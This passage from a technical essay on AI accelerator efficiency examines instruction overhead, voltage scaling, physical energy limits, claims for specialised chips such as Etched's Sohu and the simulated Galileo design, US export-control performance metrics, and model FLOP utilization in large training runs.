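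On these numbers, a GPU would use at most 1.27 times as much energy as a chip that did only half-precision matrix products and needed no instructions. The real saving would be smaller, because the table leaves out most of the energy a real chip uses, and instructions are a smaller share of that larger total. The table's 1.5 pJ for a scalar multiply-add is exactly Horowitz's figure for one 16-bit multiplication and one 16-bit addition, so the arithmetic column seems to exclude long wires, shared SRAM, HBM and leakage (current that flows through transistors even when they don't switch). If instructions add 27% to the H100's 0.30 to 0.77 pJ of arithmetic, they use 0.08 to 0.21 pJ of the 1.4 pJ total, and removing them would make the chip only 1.06 to 1.17 times as efficient.

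This is consistent with claims that specialised chips are hundreds or thousands of times as efficient as ordinary ones, because those claims usually compare them with a CPU. By Dally's figures, a 28 nm CPU spends about 250 pJ on an instruction whose actual work, a 16-bit addition, takes 0.032 pJ. Because there is so much overhead to remove, a special 40 nm unit for comparing gene sequences was 26,000 times as efficient as a CPU made on a much newer 14 nm process.

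AI chips have already made that move. In slides for a 2026 workshop at Stanford, the computer architect John Hennessy puts control logic at 2% of the silicon in Google's TPU v2, compared with 30% in an Intel CPU core. Memory also limits how much energy specialisation can save. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) argues that specialised units can cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 1,000 only when the memory system is mostly idle, because in most CPU programs memory uses more energy than the processor.

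### Trading silicon for voltage

A bigger saving is available from lowering the voltage. Every wire and transistor gate stores a little charge when it switches on, and the chip turns the stored energy into heat when it switches off again. The energy for each change is

E = ½CV²

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the wire or gate holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage. The capacitance depends mostly on the process and the layout, but the chip's operator can change the voltage. By this formula, going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts halves the energy, and going from 1.0 to 0.5 volts cuts it to a quarter.

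The drawback is that transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so the clock has to slow down and the chip needs more arithmetic units to do the same work in the same time. Dally puts the practical minimum at about 0.5 volts today. Below that, chips become too slow, and leakage starts to matter because current leaks throughout each operation and operations take longer.

The operating ranges of several small AI chips, listed in Dally's slides, show how steep this trade is. In the table below, the energy saving comes from the formula, and the areas are calculated by assuming that speed grows in proportion to the amount of silicon.

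| Chip | Voltage | Clock (MHz) | Energy saving per operation | Area needed for the same speed | Area needed to use the same power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chip for several formats | 0.75 → 0.55 | 1,600 → 1,000 | 1.9x | 1.6x | 3x |
| 5 nm inference chip | 0.90 → 0.55 | 1,196 → 332 | 2.7x | 3.6x | 10x |
| 5 nm NVIDIA test chip | 1.05 → 0.46 | 1,760 → 152 | 5.2x | 11.6x | 60x |

The last column is the relevant one if power is the limit and the goal is speed. Suppose an H100 ran at 0.75 volts and behaved like the 7 nm chip. At 0.55 volts, each die would run at 62.5% of its original clock speed and use about a third of the power. Three such dies would fit into 700 watts and together do 3 × 0.625 = 1.9 times as much arithmetic as the original. But lowering the processor's voltage doesn't reduce the energy used by HBM. If HBM takes 134 of the 700 watts, the efficiency gain shrinks from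 1.9x to 1.6x.

Lowering the voltage also costs a lot of money, because it takes more chips to reach the same speed. Ho and colleagues report a price of $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, and estimate that running one at full power for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity. Matching one H100's speed at the lower voltage would take 1.6 of them, which would add $18,000 in hardware and save about $1,100 in electricity. At those prices, the electricity savings alone don't justify the extra chips. They may be worthwhile if a data centre can't get more electricity, or if the buyer pays closer to the cost of manufacturing. NVIDIA's price includes a large margin, and Ho and colleagues note that power costs are becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing alone.

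At 0.46 volts, NVIDIA's small, slow test chip performed 39 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about 14 times as many as the H100 at its dense 8-bit rate and 700 watts. The comparison isn't fair, because the test chip used integers, half of its inputs were zeros, and it had only 141 kilobytes of memory and no DRAM. Lower voltage explains perhaps a factor of 2.7 of the difference.

### What happens at the power limit

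The H100's peak rate assumes a clock of 1.83 GHz. If the chip reaches its 700-watt power limit, it throttles, lowering its clock and voltage until it is back within the limit. Whether it can sustain 1.83 GHz without throttling depends on the numbers it is multiplying. A wire uses switching energy only when its value changes, so multiplying a matrix of zeros takes less power than multiplying a matrix of random numbers. Dally (2021) estimates in *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators* that a normal addition flips about half the bits in the running sum.

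Throttling lowers the voltage along with the clock speed, so power falls faster than speed does. For the 7 nm chip in the table, power falls threefold while the clock speed falls by a factor of 1.6, so power grows roughly as the clock speed to the power of 2.3. If the H100 followed the same curve and needed 840 watts at full clock speed, it would have to slow down by about 8% to stay within 700 watts. If it needed 1,000 watts, it would have to slow down by about 14%.

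Throttling limits MFU, which compares a run with the peak at the full clock. A chip that throttles by 14% can't exceed 86% MFU, however good its software is. This effect is far too small to explain why Meta's chips reached only 400 trillion FLOP per second. Still, saving energy can directly speed up a chip at its power limit. For instance, if software moves less data, the chip can spend the saved power on arithmetic and raise its clock.

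Operators can also use this curve by capping each chip's power. Capping a 700-watt chip at 490 watts would cut its power by 30% and its speed by about 14%. A data centre with a fixed power supply could then run 43% more chips and do about 1.22 times as much work in total, ignoring the power for servers, networking and HBM. The extra speed comes from buying more chips, as in the example with three dies.

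### How far away are the physical limits?

There is a minimum to the energy of ordinary computing, whatever the design. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so when it outputs 0, there is no way to tell from the output which of the three other combinations went in.

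Even if each of the H100's 80 billion transistors erased a bit in every clock cycle, the chip would use about 1,700 times the minimum energy set by this limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) makes the same pessimistic assumption for a machine with four CPUs and also finds a gap of about three orders of magnitude. If only a tenth of the transistors switch in a typical cycle, the H100's gap is ten times larger. The only way around the limit is reversible computing, which would take a very different kind of chip. In reversible computing, the inputs can always be reconstructed from the outputs, and the circuits recover most of their energy.

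Conventional chips can't get close to the Landauer limit either, because heat would flip bits at random if they stored so little energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much. They also include the wires, which gives a more realistic limit:

energy per FLOP = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per length × V²)

They then estimated how far each quantity could go.

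| Quantity | Range at the limit | With the process fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor switches per 4-bit FLOP, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | Open to better design |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Mostly excluded |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nm | Excluded |
| Capacitance of the wires | 0.2 to 2 pF per centimetre | Excluded |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Open down to about 0.5 volts |

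The lowest estimate of the number of switches assumes a simple 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in any cycle. The highest assumes that all 300 switch and that control logic and other overheads multiply the total by ten. Ho and colleagues inferred from the H100's power that it has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, roughly five times the spacing between transistor gates on a leading process. They assumed this ratio would hold as transistors shrank, so shorter wires depend on smaller transistors. The wires' capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007. Lowering it much would take new insulating materials or a different wire geometry, either of which would change the process.

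Supply voltage depends only partly on the chip process. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but it then passes only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy saving. Studies of real circuits find that total energy is lowest near 0.2 volts, because below that the added leakage outweighs the saving from a lower voltage. Ho and colleagues also cite an estimate of 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 is needed to keep leakage low and 0.3 to deliver enough current. That agrees with Dally's figure. Running at a much lower voltage and still reaching a useful speed would probably require better transistors.

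Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from these ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. Assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation runs from about 40 to about 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Dividing by 16 may underestimate the 16-bit efficiency, because the energy for additions and data movement grows more slowly than the energy for multiplications. But the estimate only includes wires near the arithmetic units and leaves out the energy for reaching DRAM.

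Most of this improvement would need a new process. We can roughly estimate how much wouldn't by applying the same method to the H100's existing transistors. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit FLOP it performs per cycle. If a tenth of them switch, each FLOP takes 14,800 switches. The middle of Ho and colleagues' range is 300 switches for a 4-bit FLOP, which scales to 4,800 for a 16-bit one, about a third of the H100's number. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would also halve the energy, for a total gain of about six times. The remaining factor of about 35 would have to come from smaller transistors, shorter wires, new materials and voltages below 0.5 volts.

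The sixfold gain is very uncertain because it depends on the middle of a range that spans a factor of 100. The gain would be about 60-fold at the optimistic end, while the H100 would already beat the supposed limit at the pessimistic end. But the estimate from Horowitz's energy figures gives a similar result. If everything except arithmetic used no energy, the H100 could be 1.8 to 4.7 times as efficient, and halving the remaining energy by lowering the voltage would raise that to about 4 to 9 times. A real chip would gain less because it has to move data, and at half a volt it would need much more silicon to reach the same speed.

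Dally sounded more optimistic at the end of his 2023 talk on energy efficiency. He said there were "several orders of magnitude left", but that progress was getting harder. He listed ways to get there, including smaller numbers, fewer operations, skipping zeros, lower voltage and shorter distances. Much of that list isn't available when the number format is fixed and the model is dense.

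## How much more arithmetic could the same silicon area hold?

Running a chip at half a volt takes a lot of silicon, but a GPU may have silicon to spare. In 2024 the American start-up Etched used this argument to promote a chip that could run only transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. Etched wrote that GPUs' arithmetic per unit of chip area had been nearly flat for four years, and estimated that only 3.3% of the H100's transistors multiply matrices. If that estimate is right, a chip that did little besides multiply matrices could hold many times as many multipliers in the same area, on the same process and in the same number format.

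NVIDIA's figures support the claim of flat throughput for only two of those four years. The A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 826 square millimetres, or 0.38 trillion per square millimetre. The H100 reached 1.21 trillion per square millimetre two years later, partly because of a finer process. From the H100 to a single Blackwell die, the figure rose by only about 8%.

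### Counting the multipliers

The 3.3% comes from estimating how many transistors the H100's multiply-add circuits use. The chip has 528 matrix units with 512 of these circuits each, about 270,000 in all. Etched assumes 10,000 transistors per circuit, so together they would use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors. The number of circuits is right, since 270,000 multiply-adds per cycle at 1.83 GHz match the H100's peak BF16 throughput. The assumed 10,000 transistors per circuit needs more checking.

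In *Reiner Pope*, Patel's interview with the head of MatX, another chip start-up, Pope builds a multiplier from logic gates. Multiplying a number of p bits by one of q bits takes p × q AND gates, one for each pair of bits. Small circuits called full adders then sum the results. Each full adder replaces three bits with two, so reducing everything, including the running sum, to a single number takes about p × q of them. A 16-bit floating-point number has up to 11 significant bits, so its multiplier needs about 121 AND gates and 121 full adders. At the textbook 6 transistors per AND gate and 28 per full adder, that is about 4,100 transistors. The circuit must also add the exponents, line up the numbers before summing them in 32 bits, and store results between clock cycles, so a total of 10,000 transistors is plausible.

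Many of the other 97% of the transistors are also necessary. The H100's shared cache and the fast memory in its processors hold about 84 megabytes, which takes another 4 billion transistors at the usual six per bit. The multipliers would be useless without this memory. A transformer chip also needs registers, memory controllers and links to other chips. The calculation doesn't separate programmability from everything else a chip needs, so it doesn't support Etched's claim that programmability accounts for the "vast majority" of a GPU's area.

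Google's TPUs, which use very little silicon for control logic, suggest that removing programmability gains much less. TPU v3 does at least 1.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per square millimetre as NVIDIA's V100, which is also a 16 nm-class chip, while Etched's calculation would seem to allow 30 times as much. TPU v3 also draws 1.5 times as much power as the V100.

### Dark silicon

The main reason for the gap is that multipliers use a far larger share of a chip's power than of its area. At peak speed, arithmetic takes an estimated 21% to 54% of the H100's 700 watts, although the multipliers are only about 3% of its transistors. They work in nearly every cycle, while most other transistors are idle most of the time. Filling the die with multipliers would give the chip 30 times as many, and running them all at full speed would take 4 to 11 kilowatts for the arithmetic alone. Computer architects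 call the part of a chip that must stay off for lack of power *dark silicon*.

Designers can still use the extra area by running more units at a lower voltage. With this approach, a GPU needs three dies to do 1.9 times as much arithmetic within the same power. A specialised chip with three times the usual number of matrix units might do the same on one die. Specialisation therefore offers more than a small saving in instruction energy, but the gain is about twofold, and somewhat less after subtracting the memory's power.

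Better heat control also helps a little. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, an inference system, runs every operation on a schedule set in advance, so it can spread heat evenly instead of slowing the whole chip for its hottest spot. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), NVIDIA puts the gain at 10% to 11% under a fixed thermal limit.

Memory bandwidth is a separate constraint. Suppose a chip multiplies two large 16-bit matrices and keeps a square block of t × t running sums in its SRAM. At each step it fetches t numbers from each matrix (4t bytes) and performs t² multiply-adds (2t² FLOP), or t/2 FLOP per byte. The H100 must perform 295 FLOP per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully used, so t must be at least 590, and the running sums (four bytes each) fill 1.4 megabytes. A chip with ten times the arithmetic and the same memory bandwidth would need t = 5,900, and the sums would fill 139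 megabytes.

So the SRAM needed grows with the square of the increase in arithmetic, and ten times the multipliers would need more SRAM than the H100's caches and local memories combined. That SRAM would take about 7 billion transistors, which would still fit on the die. But reading from a large memory takes much more energy than reading from a small one, which makes the power problem worse. The extra multipliers would also speed up only matrix products. Operations that use each number only once or twice would run no faster.

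### Etched's twentyfold claim

Etched's proposed chip, Sohu, was supposed to run inference 20 times as fast as an H100, but it couldn't train models. A server with eight Sohu chips was supposed to process over 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model.

The comparison is at least fair on number formats, since it uses 8-bit floating point and no sparsity. Each request has 2,048 tokens of input and 128 of output, and the H100 result is a calculation based on NVIDIA's inference software. The 500,000 figure must include input tokens, because if it counted only output, the baseline's eight H100s would have to run at nearly four times their peak.

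Each token takes about 140 billion FLOP (two per parameter), so each Sohu would perform about 8.8 quadrillion useful FLOP per second. Etched says Sohu uses over 90% of its peak, which puts the peak at about 9.7 quadrillion, 4.9 times the H100's in the same format. The H100s in the comparison use about 22% of their peak. So the factor of 20 is roughly 5x higher peak throughput multiplied by 4x better utilization.

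Training has much less room for improvement in utilization. Meta's H100s already reached 38–43%, so raising that to 90% would make them only about 2.2 times as fast.

The choice of requests also helps Sohu. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, much as in the forward pass of training, but it must generate each user's output one token at a time. Etched's example batch combines 2,048 input tokens from one user with one output token each for 127 other users. Processing this batch takes about 1,400 FLOP for every byte read from memory, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. Long answers to short prompts would need much more memory traffic for the same number of tokens.

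Power is harder to explain, because at the H100's energy per 8-bit operation, 8.8 quadrillion FLOP per second would take about 3 kilowatts per chip. Etched's 2024 post doesn't mention power. In July 2026, Etched (2026) named power and memory as the two bottlenecks for inference, and said that heat forces chips to slow down before they reach their peak. It addresses this with a low-voltage design. According to ServerNews' *Etched заключил контракты на поставку чипов для ИИ-инференса*, a Russian news report, the chip runs at half the usual voltage and sustains over 80% of its peak on very large mixture-of-experts models. Halving the voltage cuts switching energy to a quarter, which is about the reduction needed to reach the speed claimed in 2024 on 700 watts.

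Etched has also stopped limiting its chips to transformers. In 2024 it wrote that its chips would be useless if another kind of model replaced transformers. In June 2026 it announced a working chip that also runs Mamba, a model with a quite different structure (Etched, 2026). Perhaps the company found that hard-wiring one architecture saved too little to justify the risk. The chip is made on TSMC's N4P process, which is closely related to the H100's, so good measurements of the chip would help show how much design alone can improve performance.

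No such measurements seem to exist yet. Etched (2026) reported in August that it had shipped its first rack to Jane Street, a trading firm that is an investor in Etched. Jane Street said it was "pleased with the early results" but gave no numbers. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, noted in a mid-2026 update that there were still no independent benchmarks.

There is more evidence on Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, though each GB300 package was 20–25% faster. These are OpenAI's own figures, but Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) write in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that OpenAI also invited their research firm, SemiAnalysis, to benchmark the chip in its labs.

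Little of Jalapeño's advantage seems to come from packing in more arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists its 8-bit peak as 3.4 quadrillion FLOP per second at 700 watts, or 4.9 trillion FLOP per joule, compared with 4.5 trillion for the B200. OpenAI's engineers concentrated on memory bandwidth and on keeping data near the units that use it, both of which matter more for inference than for training. Microsoft's inference chip has higher peak arithmetic. *Maia 200* (Hoefler, 2026) lists 5.07 quadrillion 8-bit FLOP per second within 750 watts, or 1.5 times the B200's rate per joule, though newer manufacturing may account for some of the gain.

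### A claim about training

MatX is more relevant here because it plans to sell chips for training as well. On its website, MatX promises ten times more computing power for the world's largest models, but it doesn't say which chip it is comparing with, or whether the factor is per chip, per watt or per dollar. It says it optimises for performance per dollar first. A tenfold gain in performance per dollar could come partly from charging less, since NVIDIA's prices include a large margin, and that wouldn't require more arithmetic per square millimetre.

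As an example, MatX says individual researchers could train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch every day, and it puts training runs of this class at about 10²² FLOP. Doing that in a day takes about 290 H100s at 40% utilization, or 29 chips that are each ten times as fast. The example shows what a tenfold improvement would make possible, but it isn't evidence that MatX has achieved one.

Google uses a systolic array, which is a grid of multipliers. A larger grid reuses each number more often but leaves more cells idle when the matrices are small. A 256×256 grid that holds a 128×128 matrix uses only a quarter of its cells. MatX describes a "splittable" array that combines the efficiency of a large grid with high utilization on smaller matrices. Presumably the chip can divide the grid into parts that work on different matrices. This could help mixture-of-experts models, which break a layer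 into many smaller matrix products, but the grid is rarely too large for a dense model with layers as wide as Llama's.

MatX also mentions "a fresh take on numerics", so some of its gain may come from a new number format rather than from better use of silicon. It has not yet produced evidence that others can check. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that MatX had announced $500 million in funding and expected to send the finished design to the manufacturer within a year, so independent training results look unlikely before 2027.

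### What more arithmetic does for a whole program

*Defying Moore*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, is the most direct attempt to separate the contribution of design from that of manufacturing. It divides a program's running time into three shares, for work that depends on arithmetic speed (r_c), on memory bandwidth (r_bw) and on delays that neither explains (r_l). If these kinds of work become s_c, s_bw and s_l times faster, then

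speedup = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_bw/s_bw + r_l/s_l)

The study uses this three-part form of Amdahl's law to estimate how much faster a chip of fixed size would be if it moved from 12 nm to 3 nm. The finer process fits 6.7 times as many arithmetic units into the same area and runs them 2.165 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. Memory bandwidth stays the same because the memory chips don't depend on the process used to make the processor. The study assumes that latency-bound work speeds up only by a power of the 6.7-fold increase in density. If that power is a square root, s_l is 2.6.

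For language models the study uses shares of 0.64 for arithmetic, 0.26 for bandwidth and 0.10 for latency:

1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

So the chip has over 14 times as much arithmetic but runs the program only 2.9 times as fast. The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is 1.45 times. In a test on real chips, the formula predicted that the A100 would be 2.3 times as fast as the V100 on BERT, a language model from 2018, and the measured factor was 2.1. It was less accurate for a recommendation model, with 1.8 predicted and 1.2 measured.

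The 2.9 is less of a ceiling than the study suggests. The formula needs the shares of time on the older chip, but the study computed the 0.64 for a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100, where arithmetic takes a smaller share. On the V100, a 12 nm chip, the study measured 72% for arithmetic, 25% for bandwidth and 3% for latency when running BERT. With those shares, the gain is 3.2 times. For a large model that spent 90% of its time on arithmetic and the rest on memory, the gain would be about 6 times. However, the 14.5 is probably too high, because it would be hard to power 6.7 times as many units at more than twice the clock speed.

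The same formula applies if the extra arithmetic comes from better design on an unchanged process. Using the V100's shares of training time for BERT, ten times the arithmetic would make training 1 / (0.072 + 0.25 + 0.03) = 2.8 times as fast, and unlimited arithmetic would make it only 3.6 times as fast. Larger models would gain more, but a chip like the one Etched imagined in 2024 would also need much faster memory.

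AMD's recent chips show how hard it is to attribute a gain in density to design. Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026) reports that the MI355X has 1.9 times the 8-bit throughput of the MI300X, with compute dies of the same size. AMD redesigned the matrix hardware, doubling what each compute unit does per cycle, but cut the number of active units per die from 38 to 32. Each die therefore does 1.68 times as much arithmetic per cycle. But AMD also moved from a 5 nm to a 3 nm process, which fits 1.57 times as much logic into the same area, according to the scaling table in *Defying Moore*. That leaves a factor of only about 1.07 for the design, although AMD also had to fit in support for new 4-bit and 6-bit formats.

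### A 12 nm design against newer chips

*Defying Moore* then considers what design alone can do. It proposes a chip called Galileo, with thousands of small processor cores that each work on 512-bit rows of numbers. In Galileo, a small helper core sends data to the cores that will need it, whereas a GPU core fetches most of its data on request. One message can serve several cores, and a dedicated circuit rearranges matrices on the way. The study compares two 12 nm versions of Galileo, G7 and G5, with NVIDIA's chips.

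| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm class |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Clock (GHz) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Rated power (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Average energy per operation (pJ) | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Training speed | 2.2x the A100 | – | 1.1x the H100 | – |
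| Training per joule | 6x the A100 | – | 3.0x the H100 | – |

If these numbers are right, design matters a great deal. G7 would outperform a chip from a newer process while using 60% of the area. It would also do 4.2 times as much arithmetic per square millimetre as NVIDIA's own 12 nm chip, the V100, with a factor of about 1.6 coming from G7's higher clock.

But nobody has built Galileo, so its speeds come from a simulation and its power and area from standard estimation tools, while NVIDIA's results come from real machines. A simulation can easily miss the small delays that keep real chips below their peak speed. The 2.4 GHz clock is also ambitious, since the V100 runs at 1.53 GHz and draws 300 watts.

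The workloads are another weakness, because BERT is the only language model among them. The others are image recognition, speech recognition, medical imaging and recommendations. G5 was slower than the H100 at training BERT. According to the study, this was because the H100 automatically used 8-bit numbers, which G5 could also do, so a comparison at fixed precision might look better for Galileo. However, the H100 in the table is the 350-watt version, and the 700-watt version that Meta used has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The study also covers only training on a single node. With 32 gigabytes per chip, G5 would need 2.5 times as many chips as the H100 to hold the same model, and those chips would have to exchange more data.

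The sixfold energy saving is larger than Dally's estimate that instructions account for only about 11% of a GPU's energy would suggest, partly because his figure is for a matrix unit at work, while *Defying Moore* averages over whole programs. If the A100 draws its rated 250 watts, 2.8 picojoules per operation means it performs only 89 trillion operations per second, 29% of its peak. When the A100 trains ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, half its time goes to batch normalization, which rescales the data between layers and needs little arithmetic. Only 31% goes to the convolutions, which are the network's matrix products. Most of the chip's energy is therefore used while waiting and moving data.

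At peak speed and rated power, the A100 uses 0.80 picojoules per operation and G7 uses 0.62, so G7 is only 1.3 times as efficient. Allowing for G7's older process would raise that to about 2.1 times. A large language model keeps the matrix units much busier than ResNet-50 does, so G7's advantage there should be closer to 2.1 times than to six.

The rest of the sixfold figure depends on how much power Galileo would draw. At rated power, G7 would do 2.75 times as much training per joule, because it would be 2.2 times as fast and use 200 watts instead of 250. G5 would do only 1.1 times as much per joule as the H100, because it is 1.1 times as fast and has the same rated power. The study's figures of 6x and 3.0x therefore imply that Galileo runs well below its rated power while NVIDIA's chips run close to theirs. That could be true, but confirming it would require measurements on a real chip.

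A good chip also needs good software, which *Defying Moore* calls a significant hurdle. Software is probably a bigger hurdle for training than for inference. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, explain that a training chip has to support far more operations because researchers constantly change the models they train. They found Amazon's Trainium3 chip much improved, but they still ran into bugs and thought its software was "nowhere close" to being as mature as NVIDIA's. For inference, the gap has mostly closed. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, report that Trainium3 and Google's TPUs now match or beat NVIDIA's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens.

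### Performance density in US export rules

The US government has a practical reason to measure how much arithmetic fits on a given area of silicon, because it restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department's rules of October 2023 define

total processing performance = 2 × (trillion multiply-adds per second) × (bits per operation)

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two FLOP. The rate is the theoretical peak without sparsity, and if a chip supports several formats, the total uses the one that gives the highest result. Performance density is this total divided by the die area in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors that manufacturers introduced at about 16 nm.

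The strictest US export controls apply to data-centre chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and to those with a total of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The density threshold stops sellers from getting around the limit on total performance with many small chips. A designer can still stay below the density threshold by spreading the same arithmetic over more silicon, but this makes the chip more expensive.

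| Chip | Process | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 4 nm class | 15,824 | 19 |
| B200 (two dies) | 4 nm class | 36,000 | about 21 |
| Galileo G7 (simulated) | 12 nm | 5,184 | 10 |
| Galileo G5 (simulated) | 12 nm | 9,440 | 11 |

Multiplying by the number of bits removes most of the benefit of shorter formats. The H100 gets the same total in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, because it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The same is true of Microsoft's Maia 200 at 8 and 4 bits. The correction is imperfect because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so halving the length can sometimes more than double the rate. Jalapeño is about four times as fast in its 4-bit format as in its 8-bit one, which raises its total from about 27,000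 to 54,000.

In January 2026 the department kept these measures but relaxed its licensing policy. It began to review exports to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a total below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, which has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but faster memory, is within both limits, but the B200 is not.

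The limits don't name a chip process, so they would apply to a good enough design on an older process. If Galileo performed as simulated, both versions would exceed the 4,800 limit at 12 nm and have a higher performance density than the A100.

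## How much can software recover from chips that stand idle?

Export rules rate chips by their theoretical peak arithmetic speed, but no training run gets close to that peak. Meta's H100s did useful work at 38–43% of it. Chip buyers have already paid for the unused capacity, and better software could recover some of it without changing the chips.

The identity for training time sets a limit on how much. If the computation C, the number of chips and their peak throughput all stay the same, only utilization can change, so

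speedup = new MFU / old MFU ≤ 1 / old MFU

A run at 40% MFU can become at most 2.5 times as fast, because the chips would then be doing useful arithmetic in every cycle. Including time lost to crashes and restarts, Meta's utilization averaged about 35% over the whole run, which raises the limit to 2.9 times. Any larger speedup must involve a shorter number format, less computation or different chips.

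### What large runs have reached

Google introduced MFU in 2022 with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model for which it reported 46%. The highest figure for a run on more than ten thousand chips may still be the 55% that ByteDance reported in 2024 for MegaScale, its training software. That was 1.34 times the MFU of Megatron-LM on the same chips, although ByteDance also changed the model slightly to make it easier to run in parallel.

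Newer runs mostly use 8-bit arithmetic and mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek reported utilization for DeepSeek-V3, Meta reported a rate per chip for Llama 4 Behemoth, and NVIDIA has since benchmarked DeepSeek-V3 on its Blackwell-based GB200. At a much smaller scale, *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes training models of up to 32 billion parameters on gaming cards.

| Run | Chips | Format | Useful trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of the format's own peak |
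|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 127 | 46% | 46% |
| MegaScale, 175B (2024) | 12,288 A100-class | BF16 | 172 | 55% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 400 | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | FP8 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | 32,000 H100 | FP8 | 390 | 39% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA benchmark (2026) | GB200 | FP8 | 1,048 | 42% | 21% |
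| LLMQ, 32B (2025) | 4 RTX 4090 | FP8 | about 163 | 99% | 51% |

The last two columns show how much an MFU figure depends on the peak used as its denominator. DeepSeek divides by the BF16 peak, even though most of its matrix products use 8-bit numbers. Dividing by the 8-bit peak halves the result. On the gaming cards, training a 32-billion-parameter model at 3,400 tokens per second requires about 163 trillion FLOP per second from each card. That is nearly all of the RTX 4090's BF16 peak, so the reported 51% only makes sense against the 8-bit peak of 330 trillion.

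MFU can also fall while training gets faster. In NVIDIA's benchmark, switching the H100s from 16 to 8 bits sped up training but lowered MFU by a fifth. Calculating MFU from a chip's sparse peak instead of its dense peak halves it. The way attention is counted has a smaller effect. A language model ignores the half of the token comparisons that look ahead in the text, and DeepSeek's MFU for a single set-up is 44% if these count as useful work and 39% if they don't.

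A high MFU doesn't mean a chip is fast, because slow arithmetic units are easier to keep busy. Schultheis and Alistarh reached an MFU of only 29% on NVIDIA's professional L40S cards. But the L40S has an 8-bit peak of 733 trillion operations per second, so if they calculated MFU the same way for both cards, each L40S did about 30% more work per second than a 4090.

For the large 8-bit runs, 1/MFU is about 5, not 2.5. Software can't deliver all of that speedup at a fixed format, because the runs don't do everything in 8 bits. LLMQ, for example, keeps attention, the output layer and the sums of gradients in BF16. If a tenth of the arithmetic runs at the 16-bit rate, even perfect software reaches only 1 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 91% of the 8-bit peak, and Behemoth's maximum speedup drops to about 4.6 times. That is still much more room for improvement than dense BF16 runs have, but much of the shortfall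 comes from the structure of mixture-of-experts models, which produce smaller matrix products and more traffic between chips, so software alone may not be able to recover it.

### The roofline model

Whether an operation can use the arithmetic units fully depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for every byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, combines this with two properties of the chip:

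highest possible rate = the smaller of (peak throughput) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A plot of the rate against intensity rises in a straight line and then becomes flat, like a roof. An operation on the slope is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units wouldn't help. An operation on the flat part is compute-bound.

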